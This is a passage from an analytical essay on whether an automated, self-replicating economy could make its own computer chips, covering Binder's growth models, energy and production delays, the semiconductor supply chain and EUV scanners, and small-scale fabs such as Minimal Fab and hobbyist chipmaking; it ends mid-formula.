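### What the tables leave out about chips

The tables include chip plants, so Binder's estimate is more relevant to chips than Davidson and Hadshar's, but the tables describe these plants crudely. Binder had equipment figures for only about 70 groups of industries, and gave every industry its group's average. The average for the group containing fabs, which presumably also includes firms that assemble electronics from finished chips, almost certainly understates how much equipment a fab needs per dollar of output. The tenfold test gives some idea of how much this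 matters, and suggests that the extra equipment would slow growth without stopping it.

Binder also assumes a closed economy with no trade. If an American fab buys a scanner from the Netherlands, the calculation in effect treats it as American-made, produced the same way as other American machinery of its type. This is reasonable for estimating the growth of the whole world economy, but it doesn't show that the United States, or any other single country, could build the scanner.

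### Energy

A replicating economy also has to make its own power stations, and this takes energy. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to pay back the energy. An economy that ran on such panels couldn't grow at a rate above one-tenth a day, even if everything else were free. More generally,

g ≤ 1 / T

where T is the energy payback time.

For today's technology, this is a serious objection to the shortest doubling times. In the energy section of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates an energy payback time of 1.6 years for an economy powered by large solar farms, including the energy used throughout the supply chain. This limits growth to 0.64 a year. The economy as a whole would grow at 0.48 a year, doubling in about 17 months. With fossil fuels it could double in about seven months, but would emit enormous amounts of carbon dioxide.

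Binder replies that nobody has designed solar panels to reproduce quickly. Most of a panel's mass helps it survive outdoors for decades, but in a fast-growing economy it might only have to last a year. He describes a system of thin plastic panels, with batteries and a 1,000 km power line, that could in about ten days generate the energy used to build it. After he allows for the factories and various delays, energy production could double every 9 to 23 days, depending on the design.

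This design exists only on paper, and it depends on a type of solar cell that manufacturers don't yet make on a large scale. Still, it makes it unlikely that energy would always limit growth to one doubling a year. The economy could double in weeks only if everything else could grow that fast too. Binder thinks mining and smelting probably wouldn't slow it much. But he writes that vehicles, robots and silicon chips might limit growth more, because they need much longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. He adds that they are harder to analyse from first principles.

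Binder's solar design needs a fab to make silicon switches for its power converters. These switches are much simpler than processors. He estimates that the fab would have to run for 151 days before the energy passing through it equalled the energy needed to build it, compared with 16 days for an aluminium smelter.

### Delays

Chips take a long time to make as well as a lot of equipment. Binder illustrates the effect of delays with an economy that has only one product. If its equipment could reproduce itself at rate k, but everything it made took a time L to come into use, the growth rate would be the solution of

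g = k e^(−gL)

With k at 1 a year and no delay, the economy doubles in about eight months. A one-year delay lengthens this to 15 months. With the same delay, making the equipment ten times as productive only triples the growth rate, so the economy doubles in about five months. The faster an economy grows, the more its delays matter compared with its productivity.

Binder allows 90 days for an advanced wafer to go through a fab. If the economy doubles every year, this delay is a minor problem, since the economy is only about 16% smaller when the fab starts a wafer than when it finishes. But if the economy doubles every 16 days, as Binder's solar design with batteries and a 1,000 km line might allow, it would have to start making chips for an economy about 49 times its size.

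Binder expects AI to cut most production cycles to a third. A 30-day cycle would reduce the factor of 49 to about 4, which is much more manageable but still a heavy burden. New fabs also need a long adjustment period before enough of their chips work, and he lists this among the delays AI can shorten but not eliminate. An economy that makes its own advanced chips could therefore plausibly double every year, but doubling every few weeks would require either a much faster chip process or a large stock of chips made in advance.

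### Other reasons for slower growth

Davidson and Hadshar's estimates assume that the economy reinvests everything it makes. In the comments on *The Industrial Explosion*, one of them points out that people now consume about 80% of output, and that each doubling would take five times as long if this continued. Binder replies that reinvestment is low today because there would be nobody to work in the extra factories. He expects companies and countries to reinvest much more once robots can do the work, since those that didn't would fall behind. He calculates that the economy would double every 20 months if they reinvested half of output.

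Getting started would also take time. Today's economy makes many consumer goods but few machine tools, and almost no robots that can do general physical work. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double, and electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time and two years the second.

Some work might be hard to automate. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, those freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This holds only if the freed workers can do the remaining tasks, and retraining them to repair lithography machines, for example, might take years.

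Raw materials seem less of a problem. Mining is only about 1% of output, so it could become far more expensive without slowing growth much. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised the supply of gold, which electronics need, and silver, and estimated that extracting the present supply from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy. That is a fair concern about a specific material, but manufacturers would use less gold as its price rose.

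All these calculations show how fast an automated economy could grow if someone built one. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. Binder partly accepts this, since he assumes full automation from the start.

### The smallest economy that could make its own computers

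The growth rate g in Binder's model doesn't depend on the size of the economy. If every number in x is a billion times smaller, the equation still holds with the same g. The model would therefore allow an economy with a billionth of a fab, which nobody could build. It includes the computing that a robot workforce needs, but it doesn't give the size of the smallest economy that could supply it.

Estimates for small systems, by contrast, give a size but leave out the computers. The Autofac in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, for example, imports its electronics. Its designer, Carl Feynman, explains in a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that his largest gain in speed came from making everything smaller, although ovens and electric motors don't benefit in the same way. The tiny machines could multiply first and build full-sized ones later. But chip features are already tiny,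 and a smaller fab would still have to put each wafer through hundreds of steps.

An older example is a factory that a company called Science Network offered to developing countries. Freitas and Merkle report that it cost $3.2 million, had about 3,000 square metres of floor space, and could make more than 700 kinds of small production plant, each in a shipping container. These plants made products ranging from nails and ball bearings to electrical generators. Freitas and Merkle think the factory might have been able to make a second factory, but they found no statement that it could. It needed human operators, and the products Freitas and Merkle list don't include chips.

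Dividing the yearly output of the smallest workable fab by chips' share of the economy's output gives a rough estimate of the economy's minimum size. To take invented numbers, if the smallest fab makes $5 billion of chips a year and chips are 1% of output, the economy would have to produce $500 billion a year to keep the fab busy. The same calculation applies to every supplier the fab depends on. If the only practical factory for some lens or chemical is large compared with the demand for its product, that factory sets the minimum size.

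An economy too small to use a fab fully could still keep one. If it had a tenth of the output needed to keep the fab busy, it would run the fab at a tenth of its capacity, and each chip would require ten times as much equipment. This resembles Binder's test in which robots and computing cost ten times as much and the economy doubles in 18 months instead of 11. A robot economy could therefore be much smaller than one that fully uses its fab and still grow quickly, provided it could also support the fab's suppliers.

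## How much of the supply chain would have to be copied

Companies in more than 50 countries take part in making the world's chips, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor supply chain remains concentrated exposing bottlenecks* (2025). *Global semiconductor value chain*, from the think tank interface, reports that no region has the entire production process in its own territory. For advanced chips, full closure would therefore require copying factories from more than one country.

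### Steps, machines and materials

*Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021) is the most detailed public inventory of the supply chain. It comes from Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies. It reports that a wafer goes through 400 to 1,400 manufacturing steps, depending on the product, and that this takes about 12 weeks on average and up to 20 for advanced chips. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 puts the time from wafer to finished chips at up to six months. Even if each step ruined only one chip in a thousand, about three-quarters of the chips would fail over 1,400 steps.

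A fab needs more than 50 types of machine, including ones that clean and measure the wafers between the main steps. It also uses as many as 300 materials. Besides wafers and masks, these include photoresist, acids, solvents, gases, slurries for polishing each layer flat, and blocks of metal from which machines deposit thin films. Packaging adds resins, fine wire and the small boards that connect a chip to the rest of a device.

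The table summarises the inventory. The number of fabs includes 145 research and pilot lines and comes from a database that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, built from 2025 data. The figure for how concentrated the fabs are also comes from the OECD. The other figures come from Varas and colleagues and are mostly for 2019.

| Stage | Size | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Needed for all modern chips | Three firms supply 85% |
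| Chip design | More than 30 types of chip | American firms have almost half of sales |
| Equipment | More than 50 types of machine | For 38 types, one region has about 65% of the market or more |
| Materials | Up to 300 | Four firms supply over 90% of chip-grade polysilicon |
| Wafer fabrication | 1,433 fabs | Five economies have nearly 90% of capacity |
| Packaging and testing | Follows every fab | China and Taiwan have over 60% of capacity |

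Some of these shares have changed since 2019. Varas and colleagues put China's share of wafer fabrication at 16%, and Evertiq now puts it at 24%. The list of machines and materials is less likely to have shrunk.

A material can be essential even if chipmakers buy very little of it. In 2019 they spent only about $250 million on C₄F₆, a gas for etching memory chips and some advanced processors. Suppliers in Japan, Russia and South Korea provided 88% of it. Once engineers have calibrated a plant for this gas, they can't switch to another. Varas and colleagues estimate that permanently losing one of the three main suppliers could limit flash memory production for two to three years.

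A fab built for one kind of chip can't easily make another. The OECD notes that a plant built for power chips can't make advanced processors or memory. Robots need all three, so an economy that makes its own robots would need several kinds of fab.

### Inside an EUV scanner

The EUV scanner, which only ASML makes, is the most extreme machine on the list. Each one contains about 100,000 parts. Fab Book's *One machine. One supply chain. No second source* gives its weight as 165 metric tons. The industry also uses a figure of 180 tons, which is probably the same weight in US tons (165 metric tons is 182 US tons). One scanner is about two-thirds heavier than NASA's entire seed.

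Delivering a scanner takes roughly 40 containers, three cargo planes and 20 trucks, according to Penn's *5,100 Suppliers vs. One Country*. PolicyRisk's *ASML Holding* puts the time to build one at about 18 months, and Fab Book puts installation at another six months for 250 engineers. An economy that doubled every year would quadruple in the roughly two years between the start of a scanner's construction and its first use.

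The scanner produces EUV light by hitting droplets of molten tin one by one with laser pulses. The droplets fly through a near-vacuum at 70 metres a second. PolicyRisk gives a rate of 50,000 droplets a second, which puts them 1.4 mm apart, and ASML reports 60,000 for its latest sources. Each droplet turns into plasma 40 times hotter than the surface of the sun, which emits the light in a burst. The German company Trumpf makes the laser, which has a one-megawatt power supply, more than half the power that NASA's entire seed would have generated.

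Almost every material absorbs EUV light, including glass and air, so the scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror has more than 100 layers. The newsletter writer Winston counts about eleven reflections on the way to the wafer and says each mirror reflects at most 70% of the light. Since 0.7¹¹ is about 0.02, at most about 2% of the light reaches the wafer, which is one reason the source has to be so powerful.

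The wafer sits on a table that floats on magnets. ASML's *Mechanics & mechatronics* describes tables that accelerate at up to 7 g. Sensors measure the table's position 20,000 times a second to within 60 picometres, less than the width of a silicon atom.

ASML makes only about 15% of the parts itself, and the number of companies that make the rest depends on what one counts. ASML reported 5,100 suppliers for 2025, but many of them presumably have little to do with scanners. DHL reported that 600 suppliers provided the vast majority of the components in ASML's machines around 2016. According to Varas and colleagues, 32% of the EUV scanner's suppliers are in the Netherlands, 27% in North America, 27% in Asia, and 14% elsewhere in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

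### What makes the mirrors

A factory that copied a scanner would also need whatever makes the scanner's parts. In *Turtles All the Way Down*, Saville (2026) traces the scanner's mirrors back through their suppliers. He runs a company that develops AI for machine tools, so he knows this kind of work but also has a commercial interest in showing that it matters.

Zeiss, a German optics company, makes all the mirrors. It grinds each one to within about a micrometre of the right shape. It then removes the remaining high spots with an ion beam, measures the surface, calculates the next correction and repeats the process until the typical error is 50 picometres. Saville says each pass halves the error and a mirror needs 10 to 50 passes. Reducing the error from one micrometre to 50 picometres, a factor of 20,000, takes slightly more than 14 halvings, which is within that range. Each pass takes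 days, so a single mirror takes months.

Zeiss depends on specialist suppliers. The mirrors must be made of a material that hardly expands when heated, and only Schott in Germany and Corning in the United States make one that is good enough. A blank of Schott's material spends months in a furnace while crystals form inside it. Two small German firms, NTG and scia Systems, build the ion-beam machines and make fewer than ten a year.

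Zygo, an American company with about 500 employees, makes instruments that measure a mirror by comparing it with a reference surface. For the newest and largest mirrors, Zeiss built measuring machines that weigh 150 tons each, so each one is also heavier than NASA's seed.

The reference surfaces must be polished as accurately as the mirrors they will be used to check, but engineers can make them without already having a reference that accurate. They compare three imperfect surfaces in pairs and work out the errors of each one, which lets them make a reference better than any they already have, although it takes time.

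The frames that hold the mirrors are easier to make. VDL, a Dutch engineering company, starts with two 20-ton blocks of aluminium and cuts away 85% of each one. Machining each block takes 1,300 hours, or 54 days without a break. VDL needed new halls and measuring machines nine metres tall, but Saville thinks any good machine shop could do the cutting.

Saville found machining, casting, grinding, heat treatment and measurement at every level of this branch, though he had expected something exotic at the end. This is encouraging for copying the chain, because it suggests that each level adds fewer new kinds of part than the one before, as the convergence argument requires. The scanner needs many parts that nothing else uses. The ion-beam machine needs fewer, and its vacuum chamber needs little more than good metalworking. But that metalworking is part of a large industrial economy, which no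 100-ton seed could include.

He also concludes that no amount of money could change these limits in time to affect the present growth of AI. This is too strong if he means the number of scanners. Crystals form at a fixed rate and a mirror has to go through its passes in order, but a second furnace and a second polishing line would double the output. The US government has given Corning $32 million to expand production. The slow processes mainly determine how long it takes to make the first extra scanner.

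### Chips in the machines that make chips

Most machines in the inventory contain chips. Varas and colleagues list control chips among the hundreds of subsystems in lithography and measuring equipment, and the newest fabs are almost entirely automated. Any robots that built and maintained the fabs would need chips too.

Chips would be hard to replace in a lithography scanner. The scanner measures its wafer table 20,000 times a second, which leaves 50 microseconds to respond to each measurement. ENIAC, which used vacuum tubes, needed 200 microseconds for a single addition, so electronics of that kind couldn't run the scanner.

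This dependence doesn't rule out closure. A steelworks also contains steel, and it can still make the steel for another steelworks. But the first chips have to come from outside, or from a simpler chip line that can work without them. The system would also need a stock of spare chips, since a long breakdown could otherwise leave it without the parts to repair its own chip line.

A closed system would also have to keep making old kinds of chip or redesign the machines that use them. ASML already has this problem with its PAS 5500 lithography machines, which it introduced in the early 1990s. Nearly all of them are still in use, but some of their electronics are obsolete, so the company is redesigning critical components to keep the machines running until at least 2035.

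The same programme involves recovering lost documentation and reverse-engineering parts, because experienced engineers have retired. Von Neumann's machine carried a complete description of itself, but ASML apparently doesn't have one for its own older machines. Similarly, Saville says that some of what glass furnace operators know has never been written down. AI could help recover or rediscover this knowledge, but that would have to happen before robots could copy the factories.

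### What an industrial economy already has

An economy with general-purpose robots (robots that can do most physical work) would already have part of the inventory, including electricity, steel, aluminium, concrete, common acids and gases, and ordinary machine tools. It would also have the rare-earth magnets that scanners need, because robot motors use them too.

The additional part of the supply chain consists of products with little use outside chipmaking, such as photoresist, masks, ion implanters, scanners and the purest grades of silicon. Some suppliers are hard to classify. Trumpf's lasers and VDL's frames come from general industries, but few customers outside chipmaking need them at this size or accuracy.

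Varas and colleagues don't separate the two groups, but their figures allow a rough upper estimate of the second. In 2019 the chip industry, including its equipment and material suppliers, added $290 billion of value. This is how it was divided:

| Activity | Share of value added |
|---|---|
| Chip design | 50% |
| Design software and licensed circuit designs | 4% |
| Equipment | 11% |
| Materials | 5% |
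| Wafer fabrication | 24% |
| Packaging and testing | 6% |

More than half of the supply chain's value is information, which costs almost nothing to copy if it is complete. Physical activities account for 46%, or about $133 billion.

This leaves out companies further back in the chain, such as Zeiss. Equipment and material firms sold $116 billion of goods but added about $46 billion of value, so they bought about $70 billion of goods and services from others. Some of that was ordinary metal and electricity, but even if all of it came from specialists, including it would bring the total to about $200 billion a year, less than a quarter of 1% of world output (roughly $87 trillion).

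Employment figures suggest a similar scale. ASML has more than 44,000 employees, and its *6 ingredients of a robust supply chain* estimates that each new employee in the Netherlands leads to about 2.5 more jobs in the wider network of companies. If that ratio held everywhere, ASML and its network would employ about 150,000 people, fewer than live in many medium-sized cities. That total includes the people who make and maintain ASML's older lithography machines.

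In Binder's fast-growing robot economy, electronics has almost six times its present share of output. If the chip-specific part grew in proportion, it would still be only slightly more than 1% of output. That part is hard to copy because it contains so many different things, and neither its monetary value nor its mass reflects how many.

### The cost of self-sufficient regions

Governments have considered copying parts of the chain for reasons unrelated to self-replication. Varas and colleagues estimated what it would cost if every major region made all the chips it used in 2019, including the software, materials and equipment. These are the costs beyond what the regions already had:

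| Part of the chain | One-time cost ($ billion) | Extra cost per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Design software and licensed circuit designs | 10–30 | 3–10 |
| Chip design | 30–95 | 10–35 |
| Equipment | 90–275 | 20–60 |
| Materials | 15–40 | 5–10 |
| Fabs and packaging | 755–785 | 7–10 |
| Total | 900–1,225 | 45–125 |

The lower figures assume one local company for each activity, and the higher ones up to three. The total one-time cost is 4.5 to 6 times what the entire industry spent on research, buildings and equipment in 2019. Varas and colleagues calculate that chip prices would rise by 35 to 65%, which is consistent with companies spreading the one-time cost over about nine years. BCG repeated the figure of roughly $1 trillion in a 2024 follow-up. The cost today is probably higher, because the industry is larger and its machines are more expensive. An EUV scanner could cost $150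 million in 2021, while Saville puts the newest type at more than $350 million.

SIA's members sell chips around the world, and the two organisations used these figures to argue against self-sufficiency and for subsidising some new American fabs. They had a reason to prefer a high estimate. But the estimate leaves out failed projects and any growth in demand after 2019, so it isn't obviously too high.

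This estimate is somewhat the wrong measure for a replicating economy. The $130 billion to $400 billion for software, design and equipment is mostly the cost of 5 to 15 years of research, because each region's new companies would have to reinvent what existing ones already know. An economy with access to the designs could skip much of that research. However, the equipment figure covers the companies that would develop scanners and other machines, and it isn't clear whether it also covers duplicating their suppliers, such as Zeiss and Schott.

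The more useful line, for fabs and packaging, pays for new capacity equal to 40% of what the world had. At the same price, copying all of the world's capacity would cost $1.9 trillion to $2 trillion, a little over a third of the $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment that American manufacturers had in 2022. A robot economy that could double everything else could probably afford that. Binder's model economy still grew quickly when robots and computing were ten times as expensive, which is a much larger increase than a 65% rise in chip prices.

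Cost is therefore a weak argument against copying the chain. A stronger one is that someone has to learn how to carry out a missing process before money can buy it. EUV lithography took almost four decades to get from first demonstrations to commercial fabs, and ASML alone invested $8 billion in bringing it into production.

### A smaller chain than today's

The number of suppliers in today's chain partly reflects its history in a competitive market, where nobody designed it to be easy to copy. Silicon Canals reports that ASML relied on outside companies from the start because it couldn't afford to make every component itself. If 20 companies each mill different parts for a scanner, a copy might need only one machine shop.

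A copy could also do without some materials. Chipmakers use C₄F₆ because it etches 30% faster than the nearest alternative. A plant calibrated for the alternative from the start would etch more slowly but need one fewer rare chemical. The industry has had little reason to look for the shortest possible list of materials, so nobody knows how many of the 300 a copy could drop this way.

The number of fabs could fall much further. The world has 1,433 because customers buy enormous numbers of more than 30 types of chip. A robot economy might start with one fab for processors, one for memory and one for power and sensor chips. At the prices Varas and colleagues give, the first two would cost $20 billion each and the third $5 billion, for a total of $45 billion.

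The number of factories supplying the fabs is harder to reduce. Zeiss already supplies the mirrors for all the world's EUV scanners, so there are no duplicate suppliers to remove at this point in the chain. According to longform.social, ASML considers it economically infeasible to have more than one supplier for such parts.

ASML makes several times as many EUV scanners in a year as one fab needs. A fab that processes 35,000 wafers a month and prints 20 layers of each with EUV light would need 700,000 exposures a month. ASML's current model can handle 220 wafers an hour, or about 160,000 a month if it never stops, so the fab would need five scanners, or nine if they ran at half that rate. Winston reports that ASML delivered 48 EUV scanners in 2025, enough for between five and nine such fabs.

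An economy with a single advanced fab would use only a fraction of that output. It could build a smaller scanner factory, but it would still need at least one of each furnace, polishing machine and 150-ton measuring machine, even if most of them stood idle. It would also need few replacement scanners, since about 95% of the lithography machines ASML sold in the past 30 years are still in use. The scanner factory would be busy only if the economy kept building new fabs.

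A supply chain that uses EUV to make advanced chips must also be able to build older lithography machines, which still print most of the layers in those chips. Giving up EUV would eliminate the tin-droplet source, the 50-picometre mirrors and many of the companies involved in making them, but the chips would be less advanced.

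## How small and simple a chip plant can be

A chip plant would be simpler without EUV scanners, and much simpler without large wafers, cleanrooms and masks as well. Several groups have made working silicon chips this second way, but their largest circuits have about 1,000 transistors, compared with around 100 billion in an advanced AI chip. How useful such a plant would be to a self-replicating system depends on what the system's chips must do.

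### A chip line made of cabinets

The most complete small plant is Japan's Minimal Fab, which Shiro Hara of AIST, a national research institute, began developing with public money in 2004. Its wafers are 12.5 mm (half an inch) across, compared with 300 mm in large fabs. Each machine is 294 mm wide, 450 mm deep and 1,440 mm high, roughly the size of a narrow filing cabinet (Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues, 2016, *Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product*).

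Hara told the journal Nanoindustry that lithography takes five of these machines, making transistors takes 25, and commercial production about 50. Fifty machines total 9.5 cubic metres in volume. If they averaged 140 kg each, they would weigh 7 tons, the higher of NASA's two figures for its lunar chip plant. NASA's guess therefore looks reasonable for a plant that makes very simple chips.

In 2019, AIST and Japan's space agency, JAXA, used the system to make a chip with about 1,000 transistors. The chip included a 4-bit shift register, a circuit that stores four bits and passes them along. JAXA's *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019) says that a circuit designer ran the automated machines and that the result could lead to making electronics aboard spacecraft. Yokogawa, which sells Minimal Fab lines, repeated the work in 2021. According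 to its *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production*, all of the roughly 1,000 transistors worked after packaging.

The newest version fits in a truck but carries out only part of the chipmaking process. GeekRadar's *Japan's mobileFab puts a chipmaking lesson on a truck* (2026) describes a container with three machines, which coat a wafer with photoresist, expose it and develop the pattern. The organisers plan to show it in Tokyo in December 2026 and start taking it to schools around April 2027. In a similar existing programme, AIST makes the transistors in its own laboratory and students add only the wiring.

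### Small wafers and sealed carriers

Minimal Fab does without a cleanroom by moving each wafer between machines in a sealed container filled with nitrogen, so the wafer never touches the air in the room. Such containers would help with a weakness of the NASA design, which put a chip line in the middle of a strip mine.

The drawback is that the plant handles one small wafer at a time, whereas a large fab can heat a hundred or more wafers together in one furnace. A 300 mm wafer also has 576 times the area of a half-inch one. One of the largest fabs processes more than 100,000 of the larger wafers a month, according to SemiMedia's *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production* (2020). To match that area, Minimal Fab lines would have to finish about 22 half-inch wafers a second.

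Small wafers also waste a larger share of their area. AIST (2011) showed a border half a millimetre wide where processing was imperfect. A border that wide takes up 15% of the area of a half-inch wafer but less than 1% of a 300 mm one.

SemiMedia puts the starting price of a Minimal Fab at $5.8 million, compared with up to $10 billion for a very large fab, but the lower price doesn't make its chips cheap. Hara said his machines cost about a hundredth as much as conventional ones. If both kinds take equally long per wafer, the small machines cost almost six times as much for the same area of silicon. He thought mass production could cut their price to a thousandth of that of conventional machines, which would make them about 40% cheaper than conventional machines for the same area.

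However, a small plant can deliver its first chip sooner. Hara said his machines stabilize in about 10 minutes, while conventional ones take hours, and Yokogawa says a line can finish chips in a few days. For a self-replicating factory, this speed might matter more than low cost, because a new chip line could start supplying the next copy almost immediately.

### Home-made chips

Sam Zeloof, who began making chips in his parents' garage while at school, showed how little equipment a working transistor requires. In 2018 he made an amplifier with six transistors. *Second IC :)* describes its successor, a grid of 100 transistors with 10-micrometre features, the same size as those in Intel's first processor. He used a hotplate, a furnace, a microscope, a vacuum chamber and a home-made lithography machine. He had no cleanroom, and his chemicals were impure.

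He put 12 of these grids on one piece of silicon, 1,200 transistors in all, but they don't form a single circuit. Of the 15 chips he had made, he knew of one that worked completely and two in which about 80% of the transistors worked. He hadn't yet measured the yield properly. Even if half of his 100-transistor chips worked, a circuit with 2,200 transistors, his figure for Intel's processor, would work only about once in 4 million attempts (0.5²²), assuming that faults are independent.

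Memory is at a similar stage. *Making RAM At Home In Your Own Semiconductor Fab* (Posch, 2026) reports that a hobbyist made a 20-bit memory array in a shed with its own small cleanroom. The hobbyist added the dopant by spreading a glassy liquid over the wafer, because an ion implanter was too expensive and bulky. The cells work but leak charge, and the hobbyist wants to build a much larger array.

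Students at Carnegie Mellon University started a project called Hacker Fab to make such work repeatable. ECEDHA's *Hacker Fab* says the students turned an empty room into a fab that could make working transistors within one semester. Hakim's *HackerFab the opensource semiconductor fab* (2023) puts the fab's cost at $70,000. A later Hacker Fab page (2024) sets a goal of less than $10,000 for a fab that can make 1,000-transistor chips with 10-micrometre features.

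### Writing patterns without masks

Direct writing removes the masks and the machines that make them, but the plant has to draw every layer again on each wafer.

Minimal Fab does this with ultraviolet light and a digital micromirror device, a chip covered with tiny mirrors that tilt to send light towards the wafer or away from it. Other machines scan a laser across the photoresist. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) lists a laser writer that covers 110 square millimetres a minute when drawing 0.7-micrometre features, but only 29 when drawing 0.5-micrometre features.

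Much finer features need an electron beam, which has to deliver a certain amount of electric charge to every part of the resist it exposes. The writing time is at least

T = D × A / I

where D is the charge needed per unit area, A is the exposed area and I is the beam current. Suppose D is 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre, the current is 10 billionths of an amp, and the pattern covers half the wafer. These are the times for one layer, leaving out loading and alignment:

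| Method | Feature size | Half-inch wafer | 300 mm wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser writer | 0.7 micrometres | 1.1 minutes | 11 hours |
| Laser writer | 0.5 micrometres | 4.2 minutes | 41 hours |
| Single electron beam | Below 0.1 micrometres | 1.7 hours | 41 days |
| EUV scanner | About 0.013 micrometres | Not applicable | 16 seconds |

HKUST's machine can write at most a 200 mm square, so the laser times for the larger wafer are scaled up. The scanner's time comes from ASML's rate of 220 wafers an hour. It would take about 8,900 of the slower laser writers to cover area as fast as one scanner, and their features would be nearly 40 times as wide.

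This is much less of a problem for simple chips. A chip with ten layers would need 42 minutes of laser writing per half-inch wafer, so one writer could expose about 12,500 wafers in a year. With 16 chips per wafer, each 2 mm square, that would be 200,000 chips before losses. That many simple controllers would probably be enough for a small robot factory.

Raising an electron beam's current would let it write faster, but the electrons repel one another and blur the pattern. LaPedus's *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool* explains that single beams are too slow for high-volume chip production. The American company Multibeam instead uses many small electron columns at once. VentureBeat's *Multibeam launches chip industry's 1st multicolumn e-beam lithography* reports that its system is more than 100 times as fast as conventional electron-beam systems. At 100 times the speed in the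 table, a 300 mm wafer would still take about ten hours per layer.

### Start-ups building small fabs and new lithography

In 2022, Zeloof and the chip designer Jim Keller founded Atomic Semi, which was renamed Fab2 in 2026. The company plans to mass-produce small fabs. It designs and builds all its tools itself, including pumps, valves, gas lines, vacuum chambers and lithography machines, according to *Jim Keller's startup is building a factory to mass-produce small semiconductor fabs* in Tom's Hardware. It has a site in Texas for a "fab fab", a factory that makes fabs.

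This is closer to self-replication than anything else in the industry, because one company would make both the chips and the machines that make them. But the fabs would not build the factory that makes them, and the company would still need metal, motors and other supplies. The evidence for its approach so far comes mainly from Zeloof's garage, where he made features as small as about 300 nanometres. Because the fabs write patterns with electron beams, they suit prototypes and small batches rather than mass production.

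InchFab, another American company, sells small fabs for specialised products and for training. TechRadar's *Just imagine what could get done* points out that advanced chips still need better lithography and more consistent manufacturing than compact fabs have shown.

Other start-ups are trying to replace the EUV scanner, which would simplify large fabs more than it would shrink them. Substrate, a US company, uses X-rays from a particle accelerator. Tom's Hardware's *American startup Substrate promises 2nm-class chipmaking with particle accelerators* shows test patterns with holes 30 nanometres apart, but says they may not be real laboratory results. SemiAnalysis' *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* calls the results promising but notes that successive layers line up only to within 1.6 nanometres, while the most advanced chips need about 1.0 to 1.2. It is also unclear whether the patterns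 were etched or existed only in the resist. As of November 2025, the company had raised $100 million but had no product for sale, according to Hutcheson's *Substrate X-Ray Lithography* (2025).

Lace, a Norwegian company, wants to pattern chips with a beam of helium atoms about 0.1 nanometres wide. The Next Web (2026) reports that Lace's founders hope for features up to ten times smaller than today's, if the method works at manufacturing scale. Lace still has to turn its laboratory equipment into industrial machines. It plans to sell them in the next decade, according to *Lace snags €40M for beyond-EUV litho* (van Gerven, 2026).

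### What a small plant still buys

None of the working small plants makes its own silicon. Zeloof bought 25 wafers on eBay for $45, already coated with the thin oxide and polysilicon layers that are hardest to make at home. JSAP (2016), from the Japan Society of Applied Physics, describes a method for cutting Minimal Fab's half-inch wafers out of larger ones. Small plants therefore depend on the same furnaces and distillation columns as large ones for their silicon.

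Photoresist is also difficult to obtain or make. AIST's slides list a commercial resist and developer from the Japanese supplier TOK. Zeloof found that modern resist could cost $8,000 a gallon and that suppliers wouldn't ship it to a private address. He spent about two weeks trying to make a kind from the 1950s and got visible patterns, but described the project as incomplete.

Hara's machines also need nitrogen, compressed air and a system for removing waste gases. Frost & Sullivan's *Minimal fab technology* reports that, for some products, the plant sends its wafers to a conventional fab for film deposition because small deposition machines are less developed than the others.

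*Semiconductor manufacturing* (2016), a speculative post on the blog Phobos or Bust about making chips in orbit, lists polishing pads and diamond saw blades as supplies, along with the usual acids and slurries. It suggests recycling most of these or making them on site, and says the plant would probably need people to run it.

The machines are a bigger obstacle to self-replication. Minimal Fab's exposure machine depends on a micromirror chip. A common type has 1,024 by 768 mirrors, each above its own memory cell, so it contains several million transistors, thousands of times as many as the chips Yokogawa reported making. A plant could avoid needing such a chip by returning to masks or steering a single beam, but a beam also needs precise electronics. Zeloof converted an electron microscope into a beam writer and found that 12-bit control wasn't nearly enough. Twelve bits give 4,096 positions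 in each direction, so with steps of 10 nanometres the beam can cover a field only 41 micrometres wide. He wanted at least 18 bits, which would give a field 2.6 mm wide.

Importing blank wafers instead of bare chips would also save a lunar factory no weight. The 12,500 half-inch wafers in the earlier example would weigh about 1.1 kg if they were 0.3 mm thick, and the 200,000 chips cut from them would weigh about half as much. A small fab would still let the factory make chips that nobody had thought to send.

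### Motor control

Existing small plants could make some useful circuits. A simple motor controller, for example, switches the current on and off rapidly and sets the motor's speed by changing the fraction of time the current is on. For 256 speeds, it needs an 8-bit counter, an 8-bit register and a circuit that compares them. The 16 stored bits take about 20 transistors each and the comparison takes about 100, for a total of around 420. The motor also needs a few large power transistors, which don't require fine features.

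A programmable controller is harder to make. Ellery's example, the 8051, would need about 8,800 transistors, at four per logic gate, excluding memory. That is about nine times as many as in the Minimal Fab circuits, although the chip industry passed that number in the 1970s with features of several micrometres.

Individuals can already get such chips from large fabs. *You Can Make A Microprocessor That's All Your Own* (List, 2026) reports that a video maker called Breaking Taps designed a chip with a processor, memory and peripherals, and demonstrated it running simple programs. The service wafer.space arranged production on an old 180-nanometre process. It has offered 1,000 small custom chips for $2,000, a price no home fab is likely to match. The example shows that one person can design a useful controller, but it isn't evidence that a small plant can make one.

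### What chips from older nodes can do

The industry calls each generation of chip manufacturing a process node and names it by a size in nanometres. A smaller number means a more advanced process, although the newest names no longer match any dimension on the chip.

Google's first AI chip, which it began using in 2015, is a helpful reference for older nodes. It was a 28-nanometre chip that could do up to 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second and was designed for up to 75 watts. To extend this to still older nodes, suppose a chip of the same size has features s times as wide. It fits s² times fewer transistors, and each switches about s times more slowly, so the chip does s³ times fewer operations a second. The energy of each operation follows

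E ∝ C × V²

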